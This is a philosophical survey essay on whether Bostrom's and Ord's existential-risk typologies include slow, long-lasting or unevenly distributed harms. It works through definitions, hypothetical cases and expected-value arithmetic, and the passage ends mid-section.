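# Whether existential risk typologies cover gradual, persistent and unevenly distributed harms

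## Bostrom's classifications and the three properties in question

An existential risk is a risk that humanity dies out early or permanently loses most of its potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term its standard definition in a 2002 paper. He classified such risks in that paper and again in 2013, with new names and a larger diagram. Toby Ord, also a philosopher, published a simpler scheme in 2020. Writers on the subject disagree about how these typologies treat, and should treat, harms that build up slowly, last for generations and fall on some people far more than on others.

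Suppose, hypothetically, that the neighbours of a people of two million seize their best land. No massacre follows, but each generation inherits smaller plots, worse schools, fewer speakers of the language and fewer seats in the legislature than the one before. After ten generations, or roughly 250 years, they die younger than their neighbours and own almost nothing, and nobody alive can name the year in which things went wrong. Meanwhile, the rest of humanity has grown richer. Is this an existential catastrophe, part of one, or a grave wrong of some other kind?

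The label matters in practice because Bostrom ties a rule about priorities to it. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to maximize the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he restated the rule and argued that losing the entire future would be so large a loss that reducing existential risk should dominate whenever people act from an impersonal concern for humankind. On a literal reading of maxipok, the ten-generation case is an okay outcome unless it also endangers humanity's potential as a whole.

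Bostrom calls maxipok a prima facie suggestion, accepts that there are other moral ends, and says that a risk humanity can endure may still be unacceptable. But he also offers the rule as a guide to where scarce altruism should go, and he contrasts work on existential risk with "feel-good projects" that do less good. The rule therefore gives harms outside the category much lower priority than harms inside it.

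### The 2002 scheme

Bostrom's first paper measures a risk by its scope (how many people it would affect), its intensity (how badly it would affect each of them) and its probability. Scope and intensity form a grid of six cells. A stolen car is personal and endurable, and a fatal car crash is personal and terminal. A recession in one country is local and endurable, and genocide is local and terminal. Thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. The remaining cell, global and terminal, is marked X and contains existential risks.

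Bostrom's two intensity labels, endurable and terminal, are broader than they sound. People can recover from an endurable harm or find ways to cope with it, even if the destruction is great. A terminal harm either annihilates its victims or irreversibly cripples them, so that they lose most of their potential to live the life they aspire to. Examples include death, permanent severe brain injury and a lifetime prison sentence. Bostrom's examples at the local level are permanent enslavement and a genocide that annihilates a people, which he notes has happened to several Indian nations.

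Bostrom defines an existential risk as one whose adverse outcome would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". His global endurable cell holds serious harms that fall short of this, such as moderate global warming, major worldwide recessions, a world war with conventional weapons, a "Nazi-style Reich" that lasts a decade, and a stifling cultural or religious dark age, provided it is temporary. He adds that the war or the Reich could be a local terminal risk for the groups it persecutes, so the same event can fall into two cells, depending on whose fate is considered.

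Bostrom divided the X cell into four classes, whose names echo T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper". The definitions of three of them depend on "posthumanity", his word for a society of technologically enhanced beings with much greater capacities and longer lives than ours.

A bang is the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life in a relatively sudden disaster, accidental or deliberate. Bostrom's list of possible causes starts with deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, which he then ranked as the most probable, and also includes nuclear war, badly programmed superintelligence, engineered disease, asteroid impact and runaway global warming.

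In a crunch, human life continues, but something permanently prevents it from developing into posthumanity. Civilisation might collapse and be unable to recover because earlier generations had used up the easily reached coal, oil and minerals. Or a world government might halt technological progress and use advanced surveillance to make revolt impossible. Bostrom thought crunches much less likely than bangs.

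A shriek is a future in which humanity reaches some form of posthumanity but realizes only an extremely narrow band of what was possible and desirable. One of Bostrom's scenarios begins with an upload, a human mind that runs on a computer. The upload improves itself until it surpasses everyone else, prevents others from following, and shapes the world to its own preferences.

The last class in Bostrom's 2002 typology is whimpers, in which a posthuman civilisation arises and then evolves, "gradually but irrevocably", towards the loss of nearly everything we value. Bostrom thought two such scenarios had a significant probability. One is evolutionary competition that favours beings who devote nothing to play, art or anything else unproductive. The other is conquest by a hostile extraterrestrial civilisation, which he classes as a whimper rather than a bang because a civilisation spread across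 space would take a long time to destroy. The typology therefore classifies disasters partly by their speed.

### The 2013 scheme

The later paper changes the definition slightly. An existential risk now threatens either the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or "the permanent and drastic destruction of ...". The word "premature" is new. Every species ends eventually, and humanity could end after achieving most of what it could. The philosopher Hilary Greaves likewise argues in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that early extinction is the catastrophe, and that the disappearance of *Homo sapiens* need not be one if worthy successors replace it. Bostrom allows for such successors by using "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, whatever its biology.

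Bostrom also expanded his diagram, first in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the 2008 book he edited with Milan Ćirković, and again in 2013. The 2008 version added a transgenerational row at the top of the scope axis. In *A New Typology of Risks*, Torres (2015) objected that this row covers people across space and time, while the other rows cover people only across space. The 2013 version keeps the single axis and has two rows for time. "Trans-generational" risks affect humanity for numerous generations, and "pan-generational" risks affect all, or almost all, future generations. Severity replaces intensity and has three grades: imperceptible (barely noticeable), endurable (significant harm that does not completely ruin quality of life) and crushing (death, or a permanent and drastic fall in quality of life).

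| Scope | Imperceptible | Endurable | Crushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan-generational | One original Picasso painting destroyed | Destruction of cultural heritage | X (existential risk) |
| Trans-generational | Biodiversity reduced by one species of beetle | Dark age | Aging |
| Global | Global warming by 0.01 °C | Thinning of the ozone layer | Ephemeral global tyranny |
| Local | Congestion from one extra vehicle | Recession in one country | Genocide |
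| Personal | Loss of one hair | Car is stolen | Fatal car crash |

The X marking existential risks is in a corner of the grid, so a risk must be high in both scope and severity to qualify. Destruction of cultural heritage affects all later generations but does not qualify, because life remains worth living without that heritage. Aging kills people in every generation, but it is one row down because Bostrom does not treat it as a harm to all or nearly all future generations. An ephemeral global tyranny is also excluded, because it crushes only the people alive at the time. Bostrom also suggests, but does not explore, an extension of each axis. "Cosmic" scope would cover the loss of intelligent life throughout the part of the universe that we could ever affect, and "hellish" severity would cover states worse than death.

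*S-risks* (2017), a Center on Long-Term Risk conference talk about risks of extreme suffering, explains scope more simply as how many individuals an outcome would affect, and severity as how bad it would be for one of them. Writers on AI still use the grid. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), for example, reproduces its five grades of scope and three of severity.

Bostrom then divides the X cell again and replaces "posthumanity" with "technological maturity", meaning capabilities that give humanity close to the maximum feasible economic productivity and control over nature. A mature civilisation could, for instance, settle other star systems with self-replicating probes and build minds far more capable than ours. Three of the four new classes are defined by whether humanity reaches maturity and in what condition, and the fourth by what happens afterwards.

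Human extinction means that humanity dies out before reaching maturity. Bostrom counts every such case, including those that some theories of value would judge relatively benign.

Permanent stagnation means that humanity survives and never reaches maturity. It has three subclasses:

- In an unrecovered collapse, humanity loses much of its present economic and technological capability and never gets it back.
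- In plateauing, progress levels off, perhaps somewhat above today's level but far below maturity. A stable world regime that blocks new technology could bring this about.
- In recurrent collapse, civilisation falls and rebuilds again and again until humanity finally dies out. Bostrom notes that this needs an odd sort of cause, strong enough to topple civilisation every time and never strong enough to finish humanity off.

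Bostrom uses "flawed realisation" for cases where humanity reaches maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". "Dismally" means that only a small part of the achievable value is realised, and "irremediably" means that nobody can feasibly correct the flaw later. One form is unconsummated realisation, in which humanity never puts its mature technology to good use. For example, machines without consciousness might replace people, leaving a rich world with no one to experience it. The other form is ephemeral realisation, in which humanity makes an excellent start but the conditions under which it reached maturity make later decay inevitable, for example because rival factions had formed that could not be reunited.

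Subsequent ruination covers a civilisation that reaches maturity with good prospects but permanently loses them through a later development. Bostrom includes this class for completeness, arguing that people today can do nothing about it beyond avoiding the other three. He thinks its most likely source is an encounter with intelligent adversaries from outside. He does not count the eventual heat death of the universe as subsequent ruination if humanity has by then realised a reasonably large part of its potential.

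Extinction and stagnation can in principle be identified from facts alone, but identifying flawed realisation and subsequent ruination also requires a judgement about value. Bostrom accepts that this makes existential risk partly an evaluative concept. He expects general agreement on one case, in which a small population barely survives, in misery, in a wrecked ecosystem while great technological powers go unused. He writes that this would be an existential catastrophe "if not reversed".

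The old classes correspond to the new ones only roughly.

| 2002 class | Nearest 2013 class | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Bangs | Human extinction | The 2013 class drops "relatively sudden" and adds "before technological maturity" |
| Crunches | Permanent stagnation | Technological maturity replaces posthumanity as the goal that humanity misses |
| Shrieks | Flawed realisation, mainly unconsummated | The 2013 class states outright that the flaw must be irremediable |
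| Whimpers | Flawed realisation (ephemeral) or subsequent ruination | The 2013 class depends on whether the decline was already built in at maturity |

Bostrom's 2013 classification divides the whimpers, placing his two original examples in different categories. Ruinous evolutionary competition becomes an example of ephemeral realisation, as does a race to colonise space in which the competitors burn up the resources they are racing for. Hostile extraterrestrials come under subsequent ruination. So do hostile simulators, beings who might be running our world on a computer, although Bostrom had earlier listed the shutdown of a simulation among the bangs. None of the four main definitions of 2013 mentions speed.

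### Ord's version

Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) brought the idea to general readers with a shorter definition. An existential catastrophe is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and an existential risk is a risk that threatens such destruction. Potential means the whole set of futures still open to us. Ord includes nearly complete destruction, so a case can still qualify if there is a remote chance of recovery.

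Ord recognises three kinds of outcome: extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia. In an unrecoverable collapse, civilisation breaks down across the world and the survivors cannot rebuild it. In an unrecoverable dystopia, civilisation remains, but in a terrible form with no way out. Ord sorts dystopias by who wants them. A small group may force one on everybody else, the whole population may want one because of a shared mistake, or nobody may want it but people cannot coordinate to escape.

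Ord's scheme does not classify outcomes by technological maturity. Bostrom would class a tyranny that freezes technology at today's level as plateauing, and one with mature technology as a flawed realisation. Ord would call either an unrecoverable dystopia if it could not be undone.

The EA Forum wiki entry *Existential catastrophe* uses the same wording and adds that a collapse of civilisation must be both global and irreversible to qualify. A global collapse that people could reverse counts only as a global catastrophe. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also defines existential risk by the threat to long-term potential. It treats existential risk as a subset of catastrophic risk, a broader category that includes events causing several million deaths.

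### Pace, duration and distribution

A harm is gradual if it builds up through many small steps rather than in one event, regardless of how bad the outcome is. The dispossessed people in the opening example suffered a gradual harm. If their neighbours had expelled them in a single winter, the harm would have been sudden, even if their descendants had ended up equally poor.

In everyday speech, people confuse persistent harms with permanent ones. A persistent harm lasts for generations but could still end or be repaired. A permanent harm is one that nobody can feasibly reverse at any later time, which is what Bostrom means by "irremediably". Even a harm that lasts a hundred generations may not be permanent, because Bostrom's timescale is much longer. In discussing when humanity might realise its potential, he calls a delay of several million years "brief".

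An observer also cannot tell from the victims' present state whether a harm is permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the state of a damaged world by its biological survival, civilisational capacity and meaningful human agency. Two worlds may match on all three features while the loss is temporary in one and permanent in the other, because they differ in what can still be preserved or restored. Evidence that a harm is severe or prolonged is therefore not enough to show that it is permanent. Bostrom similarly says that a plausible story of permanent collapse must explain why survivors would never rebuild.

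The same goes for the hypothetical people. Suppose that in the tenth generation only two hundred of them still speak the language. If archives hold recordings, grammars and the old land titles, a later government could restore much of what was lost. If the archives burned in the fourth generation, some of the loss is permanent, though daily life in the tenth might look exactly the same in either case.

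An unevenly distributed harm is one whose burden falls mainly on some groups. The term describes who is harmed, which is easy to confuse with what causes the harm. In *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, Liu, Lauta and Maas argue that existential outcomes may arise from many social, cultural and natural processes, most of which look harmless on their own. Such scattered causes can hurt everyone. For example, refrigerators and spray cans in many countries thinned the ozone layer, and Bostrom classifies the damage as global. Conversely, one ruler's decree can ruin one people without harming those nearby.

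The three properties often occur together, as they do in the ten-generation case, but none of them implies the others. An asteroid strike that ended all human life would be sudden, permanent and shared by everyone. A slow global decline could be gradual and fairly even, and could end either way. A typology may thus admit a harm on one count and exclude it on another, which is why the dispute breaks into three questions:

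- Does a harm that arrives in many small steps belong in the same class as a sudden one, if both end in the same place?
- Does a harm that has lasted for generations count as existential while some prospect of ending or repairing it remains?
- Does a harm that permanently crushes one people count, if the rest of humanity keeps its potential?

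## The view that slow harms are already included

Under Bostrom's 2013 definition, a risk is existential because of the outcome it could have for humanity, however quickly or slowly that outcome arrives. A harm that takes two thousand years to ruin humanity's prospects therefore qualifies, provided that the ruin is permanent and drastic.

Bostrom's reasons for caring about existential risk fit this reading. He plots world population over the last century and observes that the two world wars, the Spanish flu and the Holocaust barely show on the curve. An existential catastrophe would be especially bad, he argues, because it would destroy the future, whether or not population fell sharply. He also explains that humanity could survive and still suffer a loss on this scale, because our descendants might exist for so long that even a persistent inefficiency in how they used their resources would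 add up to one. Bostrom gives this undramatic kind of harm as the reason why flawed realisation and subsequent ruination count as catastrophes.

Other writers include slow cases without comment. One possibility that Greaves thinks a good definition should cover is extreme climate change that permanently and massively reduces the number of people the Earth can support, without bringing the date of extinction any closer.

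### Sorting a slow harm by its ending

A reader can turn the four classes of 2013 into a procedure. Follow the harm to its end, however distant, and stop at the first question that gets a yes:

1. Does humanity die out before it reaches technological maturity? That is human extinction.
2. Does humanity survive but never reach maturity? That is permanent stagnation.
3. Does humanity reach maturity in a dismally and irremediably flawed way, which includes a way that makes later decay inevitable? That is flawed realisation.
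4. Does humanity reach maturity with good prospects and then lose them for ever? That is subsequent ruination.

If all four answers are no, the harm is not an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's scheme, whatever else is wrong with it.

Suppose each generation from now on is a quarter smaller than the one before. Starting from eight billion people, fewer than a thousand would be left after 56 generations, or roughly 1,700 years. A decline that starts this way could have four outcomes, which could look identical for the first three hundred years but would be classified differently. If humanity dies out before reaching maturity, the outcome is extinction, just as it would be if an engineered plague killed everyone in a year. If numbers level off at a few million farmers who never rebuild an industrial economy, it is stagnation. If the shrinking population builds machines to do its work, reaches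 maturity and leaves behind a rich world with nobody conscious in it, it is a flawed realisation. If births recover after three centuries and progress resumes, none of these categories applies.

Taken literally, the question about extinction also covers most cases of stagnation, because a humanity that never matures will eventually die out, perhaps when the brightening sun makes the Earth uninhabitable in about a billion years. Bostrom nevertheless classifies such cases as stagnation, even a cycle of collapses that ends in extinction. The line between very slow extinction and very long stagnation is unclear, but this matters little because both are existential risks.

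A decline that starts today cannot be subsequent ruination, because that category covers only mature civilisations and humanity has not reached maturity. It also cannot be a whimper in the 2002 typology, because whimpers happen only to posthuman civilisations. Anyone who thinks a present-day decline is existential has to show that it leads to extinction, stagnation or a flawed realisation.

Bostrom's 2002 scheme has no clear category for slow extinction. A bang must be "relatively sudden", human life continues in a crunch, and shrieks and whimpers both require posthumanity. A 1,700-year slide into extinction that begins now fits none of these, although at a stretch one could call it a crunch until the last people died. It still meets the same paper's definition of an existential risk, because it would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life. The 2013 class of human extinction covers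 this case because it does not require extinction to be sudden.

### Slow harms that Bostrom thought unlikely

In 2002 Bostrom named several hazards that he had considered as possible bangs but left out, including solar flares, supernovae, gamma-ray bursts, loss of biodiversity, the build-up of air pollution and a gradual loss of human fertility. He excluded them all because they seemed too unlikely to cause a global terminal disaster. He did not object that any of them was too slow, although his definition of a bang would have allowed him to. He also listed runaway global warming last among the bangs, and hoped that people would have the technology to counteract it before it became truly dangerous.

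This evidence is suggestive but thin, because one short phrase covers a dozen very different hazards. Bostrom's treatment of resource depletion is stronger evidence. He writes that the resources needed to sustain a high-tech civilisation are already being used up, and he lists this process first among his crunches. The danger is that depletion would block recovery from some other disaster, even if it did not bring civilisation down by itself. The typology therefore includes a gradual process, already under way, as a possible cause of permanent stagnation.

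The list of crunches also includes slow genetic change, under the heading of "dysgenic" pressures. Bostrom speculated that if intellectually talented people keep having fewer children than others, humanity might eventually lack the talent on which an advanced society may depend. He gave three reasons for not worrying. IQ scores had risen dramatically over the previous century, although researchers had not settled whether the rise reflected real gains. He expected that genetic engineering would soon let parents choose some of their children's traits. He also thought natural evolution in humans was so slow that other developments would make the issue moot before it had any significant effect. A note in the 2013 paper still mentions an irreversibly degenerating human gene pool as a possible reason why survivors might never recover from a collapse.

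In Bostrom's work, then, slowness is a reason to think these harms improbable, not a reason to exclude them by definition. A slow process gives people time to respond and faster dangers time to arrive first. A probability judgement is easier to revise than a definition, and Bostrom warns that when an analysis gives a disaster a very low probability, the chance of a crucial mistake in the analysis may be much higher.

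### Slow decay in an advanced civilisation

Bostrom's fullest account of a slow existential harm is the evolutionary whimper, described in an appendix to the 2002 paper. Human evolution is slow mainly because a human generation takes at least about fifteen years. Uploads and other machine minds could copy themselves almost instantly, so natural selection among them could work far faster. Some of these beings, whom Bostrom calls hobbyists, would spend part of their resources on things that bring no return. He fears that they would be outcompeted by others that put everything into growth.

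How badly the hobbyists lose depends on property rights. If the law protected their property almost perfectly, even across cosmic distances, they would keep what they had but own a shrinking share of total wealth. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth. One group's wealth grows by 2 per cent a year, while the other's grows by 1.8 per cent because it spends money on music. The musical group gets richer every year, but its wealth relative to the other group's halves about every 350 years. After 3,500 years it owns roughly a thousandth as much as the other group. Bostrom says that such a case may or may not be a whimper, depending on how much potential is lost. Without nearly perfect property rights, the hobbyists might die out.

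The only way to prevent this may be to change the terms of competition, for example by taxing those who have no hobbies. But every society would have to join in, because one that refused to support its hobbyists would eventually outcompete the rest. Bostrom concludes that the remedy may need a singleton, his term for a single independent agent at the highest level of organisation, such as a democratic world government.

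Nobody in this story has to suffer a disaster on any particular day, but Bostrom still treats its end as an existential catastrophe, and his definition of a whimper includes the word "gradually". In 2013 he describes ephemeral realisation in similar terms, as "a flash of value, followed by perpetual dusk or darkness". These passages are hard to reconcile with the idea that an existential catastrophe has to be quick.

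Bostrom's whimper scenarios are less directly useful to someone worried about a slow harm in the present, because the decay they describe happens to a civilisation that does not yet exist. But Bostrom writes that choices made in the near term may determine whether humanity goes down a track that inevitably leads to a whimper. Once the evolutionary process or a race to colonise space has begun, stopping it could be difficult or impossible. A harm that built up over the next two centuries and left humanity split into irreconcilable blocs could matter for this reason, even if life in every bloc was comfortable at the time.

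He is much less worried about subsequent ruination, because he thinks people today can do little about it directly and suspects that it is improbable. A disaster on one planet could not kill everyone in a civilisation with many self-sustaining colonies in space. Such a civilisation would also have fewer dangerous technologies left to discover and would be much better than we are at foreseeing trouble. These protections would not apply in a slow decline that began today, because people live on only one planet and have yet to make most of the dangerous inventions.

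### Dating the loss

If choices made now can settle an outcome that takes millennia to unfold, a catastrophe may happen long before most of the suffering. Ord applies this idea to climate change in *The Precipice*. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, a forum post by Michael Aird for Convergence Analysis, quotes the relevant passages. Ord worries less that climate change will kill us this century than that our actions now might "all but lock in such a disaster for the future". In that case, he says, the time of the existential catastrophe could still be now, because this is when humanity would lose its potential. Likewise, when he estimates the risk over the next hundred years from a catastrophe with delayed effects, he estimates the chance that the point of no return will come within the century.

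*Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) uses a fictional case to show why the date of an existential catastrophe matters. A totalitarian regime takes control of the Earth and uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion or escape. The regime lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano throws up so much ash that nobody can farm for decades, and humanity dies out. The existential catastrophe could be dated to the regime's takeover or to humanity's extinction.

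The simplest definition Cotton-Barratt and Ord consider is "an event which causes the end of existence of our descendants". By that definition, the eruption was the catastrophe. They think this is wrong, because the regime had already done the worst of the damage and something was bound to cause extinction eventually. Bostrom's definition puts the catastrophe at the takeover, when humanity permanently lost its potential, even though the eruption came thousands of years later.

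Cotton-Barratt and Ord then change the story so that humanity has a slight chance of escaping the regime. It is now unclear whether the takeover counts as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition. People concerned about existential risk want to prevent this sort of event, so it seems wrong to leave it out, but if humanity does escape and recover, the loss was not permanent. They conclude that potential comes in degrees, so they propose defining an existential catastrophe as any event that destroys a large fraction of the future's expected value. Expected value is the average value of all the futures that might follow, weighted by their objective probabilities, and "value" means whatever we care about and want in the world.

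Suppose the future is worth 100 before the takeover, and that afterwards there is a 1 per cent chance of escape to a future just as good and a 99 per cent chance of a future worth nothing. Expected value has fallen from 100 to 1, so under this definition the takeover was an existential catastrophe even if people later escape. If they do, Cotton-Barratt and Ord call the escape an existential eucatastrophe, an event that greatly increases expected value. If the last chance of escape disappears instead, expected value drops from 1 to 0, and that counts as a second existential catastrophe even though it destroys only 1 unit of expected value, compared with 99 in the takeover.

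People might also live through a lock-in without knowing it. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that has secretly used advanced AI to make itself permanent, while a resistance movement still hopes to overthrow it. She thinks the takeover is the catastrophe, and that if the resistance ever learned the truth, they would only be discovering that it had already happened. A slow environmental or political decline could also pass its point of no return unnoticed, so people who waited for visible ruin before calling it a catastrophe would do so far too late.

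Dating the loss in this way answers most of the objection that slow harms are not catastrophes. The effects can unfold over any length of time, as long as there was a moment when avoiding them became impossible, or nearly so. This reply is harder to defend when there was no such moment.

### A hundred small steps

Ord seems to think that an existential catastrophe must happen at a particular moment. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Kasirzadeh quotes him as using "catastrophe" in the usual sense of "a single decisive event", rather than a combination of events that is bad in sum. Ord adds that a true existential catastrophe must by its nature be the decisive moment of human history, "the point where we failed".

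A decisive event need not have abrupt effects, though Kasirzadeh links the remark to a conventional view of AI catastrophes as abrupt. Ord accepts, in his treatment of the climate, that disaster can come long after the decisive moment. The harder part of the remark is its exclusion of combinations of events that are bad in sum, because a long series of small losses, none of them decisive, looks very much like such a combination.

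In an invented history, humanity makes one bad mistake every decade for a thousand years. In one decade governments abandon a treaty, in another they burn a mineral reserve that later generations would have needed, and in another they let a great archive rot. Each mistake removes 3 per cent of the expected value that was left just before it. After one mistake, 97 per cent of the original value remains, and after two, about 94 per cent (0.97 × 0.97). After a hundred, a little under 5 per cent remains (0.97¹⁰⁰).

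If all of that value had been lost in a single afternoon, Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition would clearly cover the loss. But none of the hundred steps removes a large fraction of the original value, or of the value left before that step. The first step removes the most, 3 per cent of the original value, and the last removes only about 0.15 per cent.

The example works only if each mistake was avoidable, so that people could have stopped in any decade. Expected value already includes losses that are certain to come. If all hundred mistakes had been inevitable from the start, the whole 95 per cent would have been lost at the start, and the case would be an ordinary lock-in with slow effects. A step can remove 3 per cent only if, until humanity took it, there was a real chance that humanity would not.

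Someone might say that the catastrophe is the step that brings the total loss up to a "large fraction". How much loss counts as drastic is a separate dispute, but Greaves regards either 50 or 90 per cent as a reasonable threshold. Half the value has gone by the 23rd step and nine-tenths by the 76th. But the 76th step removes only about 0.3 per cent of the original value and is much like the one before it, so it would be odd to single it out as the point where humanity failed.

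The alternative is to count the whole process. One of the definitions that Greaves considers makes this possible, because it compares two times and does not mention an event. An existential catastrophe occurs between an earlier time and a later one if

E₁ − E₂ > α(E₁ − X)

where E₁ and E₂ are the expected values of the future at the earlier and later times, X is the expected value if humanity were to go extinct immediately and painlessly, and α is the fraction that counts as large. Set X at zero and α at a half. By the 23rd step E₂ is 49.6 per cent of E₁, so an existential catastrophe has occurred over those 230 years, even though it did not occur in any one of them.

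Any other run of 23 steps also halves what was left when it began, so the thousand years contain four existential catastrophes end to end and dozens more that overlap. The definition is therefore a reliable test of whether something terrible has happened, but a poor way to count how many terrible things there were. Greaves leans towards a different definition for another reason. The two-time version relies on objective chances, which biology, psychology and the social sciences may each describe at a different level. The definition she prefers starts with a particular event and measures how much worse humanity's prospects would be if it happened, so it matters whether a thousand-year process can be an event.

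Cotton-Barratt and Ord's own examples suggest that an event can be slow. Their possible existential eucatastrophes include the origin of life and the rise of multicellular life and of intelligence, and Greaves adds the industrial revolution. None of these happened quickly, and if a slow gain can be an event, it is hard to see why a slow loss of the same size could not be. Cotton-Barratt and Ord include slow changes like the rise of multicellular life even though, as they point out in a footnote, the Greek word "catastrophe" originally meant a sudden turn.

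They do exclude things that fail to happen. If life never arises on a planet where it might have, they find it clearer to say that a eucatastrophe failed to occur than that a catastrophe lasted billions of years. Greaves similarly thinks one might reasonably deny that never settling another planet is an event, although something that made settlement much less likely could be one. The hundred steps count as events because each is something people did at an identifiable time.

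In a post for Convergence Analysis, Aird observes that discussions of existential catastrophe usually concern discrete events with fairly clear beginnings and ends, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. He argues that the term can also cover slow-moving catastrophes, and should cover cases in which nothing looks like a catastrophe. He draws mostly on Ord for support. Humanity could irrevocably give up further technological progress without anyone suffering at once, for instance, and Ord compares this to parents choosing not to educate their child. Ord's list of possible dystopias also includes worlds that for ever fail to recognise some key injustice. Aird adds a scenario by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in which the world goes badly wrong but there may be no single moment when people agree that it has.

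These examples are good evidence that an existential catastrophe can be quiet, but they give less support to the hundred steps. Ord's cases all involve something irrevocable, so they may well have a decisive moment that nobody noticed. Christiano's remark is about when people would recognise the failure, which leaves open whether there was a moment when it became unavoidable.

Ord's exclusion may be narrower than it first appears. The treaty, the mineral reserve and the archive have little to do with one another, so it would be a mistake to count them together as one event. But each step could make the next more likely, as when governments abandon the treaty, the resulting arms race uses up the minerals, and the poorer states that emerge from it cannot pay for archives. This looks much more like a single event, and it could be called decisive as a whole even if no particular year was. Ord's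 remark, as Kasirzadeh quotes it, does not settle whether he would agree.

Bostrom's four classes of existential risk (2013) describe how things turn out for humanity, so they do not depend on whether the harm is sudden or gradual. Plateauing, for example, in which progress levels off, need not involve an event. A sudden history and a gradual one would fall into the same class if they ended in the same place.

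If each step makes it more likely that humanity will eventually die out or stagnate, each one increases existential risk, and maxipok gives people a reason to resist from the first decade. But if each step is instead certain to reduce the value of every future still open by 3 per cent, the early steps still leave humanity with an okay outcome, and maxipok gives people no reason to prevent them except that they may lead to further steps.

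## The view that recoverable or partial losses belong outside

Bostrom's definition covers only losses that are both permanent and drastic. It therefore leaves out harms that last for generations and then end, as well as permanent losses that take away only a small part of what humanity could have had. Bostrom has a strong argument for leaving out temporary harms, but the same argument counts against leaving out small permanent ones.

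### The argument from the size of the future

Bostrom counts a temporary dark age and a ten-year Nazi-style empire as endurable because humanity could eventually recover from them, though he calls such an empire "extremely horrible". In 2002 he applied the same reasoning to the world wars, the Black Death and AIDS. These were tragic for the people they struck, but he called them "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life" because they did not determine the long-term fate of the species.

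This judgement is compatible with counting people in a dark age as much as anyone else, because vastly more people may live after them. Bostrom (2013) assumes that value adds up across lives, and that a life of a given length and quality is worth the same whenever someone lives it. He calculates that there could be at least 10¹⁶ future lives if the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can sustain a billion people at a time. If minds can run on computers and spread through space, he puts the lower bound at 10⁵².

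Suppose that a dark age halves the value of human life across the world for a thousand years, after which history returns to its earlier course. If every year of the future would otherwise be worth the same, the world loses 500 years' worth of value, or 0.00005 per cent of the value of a billion-year future. But if a billion people are alive at a time and each lives for a hundred years, ten billion people, more than are alive today, lose half of what their lives could have been worth.

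Bostrom reasons about delay in the same way. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates that every second of delay in settling the local supercluster of galaxies loses more than ten trillion potential lives, even counting only people with biological bodies. It still concludes that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. Galaxies last for billions of years, and 1 per cent of even one billion years is ten million. This is why he can call a delay of several million years "brief".

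He also points out that no civilisation can expand faster than light, so it would take billions of years to reach even 1 per cent of the resources it could eventually have. Most of the value would therefore come late. If so, assuming that every year is worth the same overstates the loss from an early dark age that does no lasting damage.

That proviso matters because a certain loss of 0.00005 per cent is as bad, in expected value, as a one-in-two-million chance of losing everything. If the dark age raised the probability of extinction by more than that, the added risk would be worse than the forty generations of misery. Bostrom similarly thinks that saving a billion lives would almost certainly matter more through its effect on existential risk, for better or worse, than through the lives themselves. On this view, people have strong reasons to prevent long-lasting harms, but mainly because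 such harms might lead to permanent ones.

### How long the future has to be

If humanity's future lasted only 10,000 years, the same dark age would destroy 5 per cent of its value. Whether temporary harms are negligible therefore depends on how long humanity can expect to last, which could be only a few thousand years even if a billion habitable years remain.

Bostrom mentions that the Stern Review, a report on the economics of climate change for the British government, assumed a 0.1 per cent chance of human extinction each year. If that chance never changed, humanity could expect to last about another thousand years, and the dark age would destroy about 32 per cent of the future's expected value. That is a substantial loss, though still below a 50 per cent threshold.

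Bostrom has good reason not to assume that such a risk lasts for ever, since he expects the danger to fall sharply once humanity reaches technological maturity. He also doesn't need to be confident of a long future. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that humanity lasts a billion years, and that otherwise it dies out within a few thousand. The expected length of the future is still about ten million years, and the dark age removes about 0.005 per cent of its value. For the loss to return to 5 per cent, the chance of a billion-year future would have to be less than one in 100,000.

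The argument is weaker for people who do not think it is bad if possible future people never exist. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom considers a form of utilitarianism in which only people who exist or will exist matter. He says that if nobody alive today can expect to benefit from settling space, extinction is bad on this view because it would shorten about six billion lives by an average of about forty years. He puts this loss in the same broad range as world poverty, hunger and disease, and concludes that preventing extinction would then be very important but would not completely override other concerns. People who hold this view cannot dismiss a disaster on the grounds that far more people could live after it.

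### A small loss that lasts for ever

Suppose that humanity permanently loses 1 per cent of the value of each year. For example, the founders of an interstellar civilisation might adopt a wasteful rule for dividing up resources and build machines that enforce it forever. Everyone lives well, though a little less well than they could have. The total loss grows with the length of the future, unlike the loss from a temporary dark age.

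| Length of the future | Value halved for 1,000 years | Value reduced by 1% permanently |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 years | 5% of the total lost | 1% of the total lost |
| 50,000 years | 1% | 1% |
| 1 billion years | 0.00005% | 1% |

A permanent loss of 1 per cent over a billion years amounts to ten million years' worth of value, 20,000 times as much as the dark age. Yet few people would call a 1 per cent loss drastic. Bostrom's scheme excludes both harms, and under maxipok a future with either one still counts as an okay outcome.

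The size of the future cannot justify counting only drastic losses as existential, because a longer future also makes a slight permanent loss larger. Bostrom writes that it might be well worth accepting a temporary dip in welfare to secure a "slightly more efficient" realisation of humanity's potential in the long term. If a slight permanent gain is worth such a dip, a slight permanent loss must be serious too.

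### Actual value, expected value and potential

Greaves's survey of possible definitions of existential risk is useful here because she asks separately what humanity must lose and whether the loss must be permanent.

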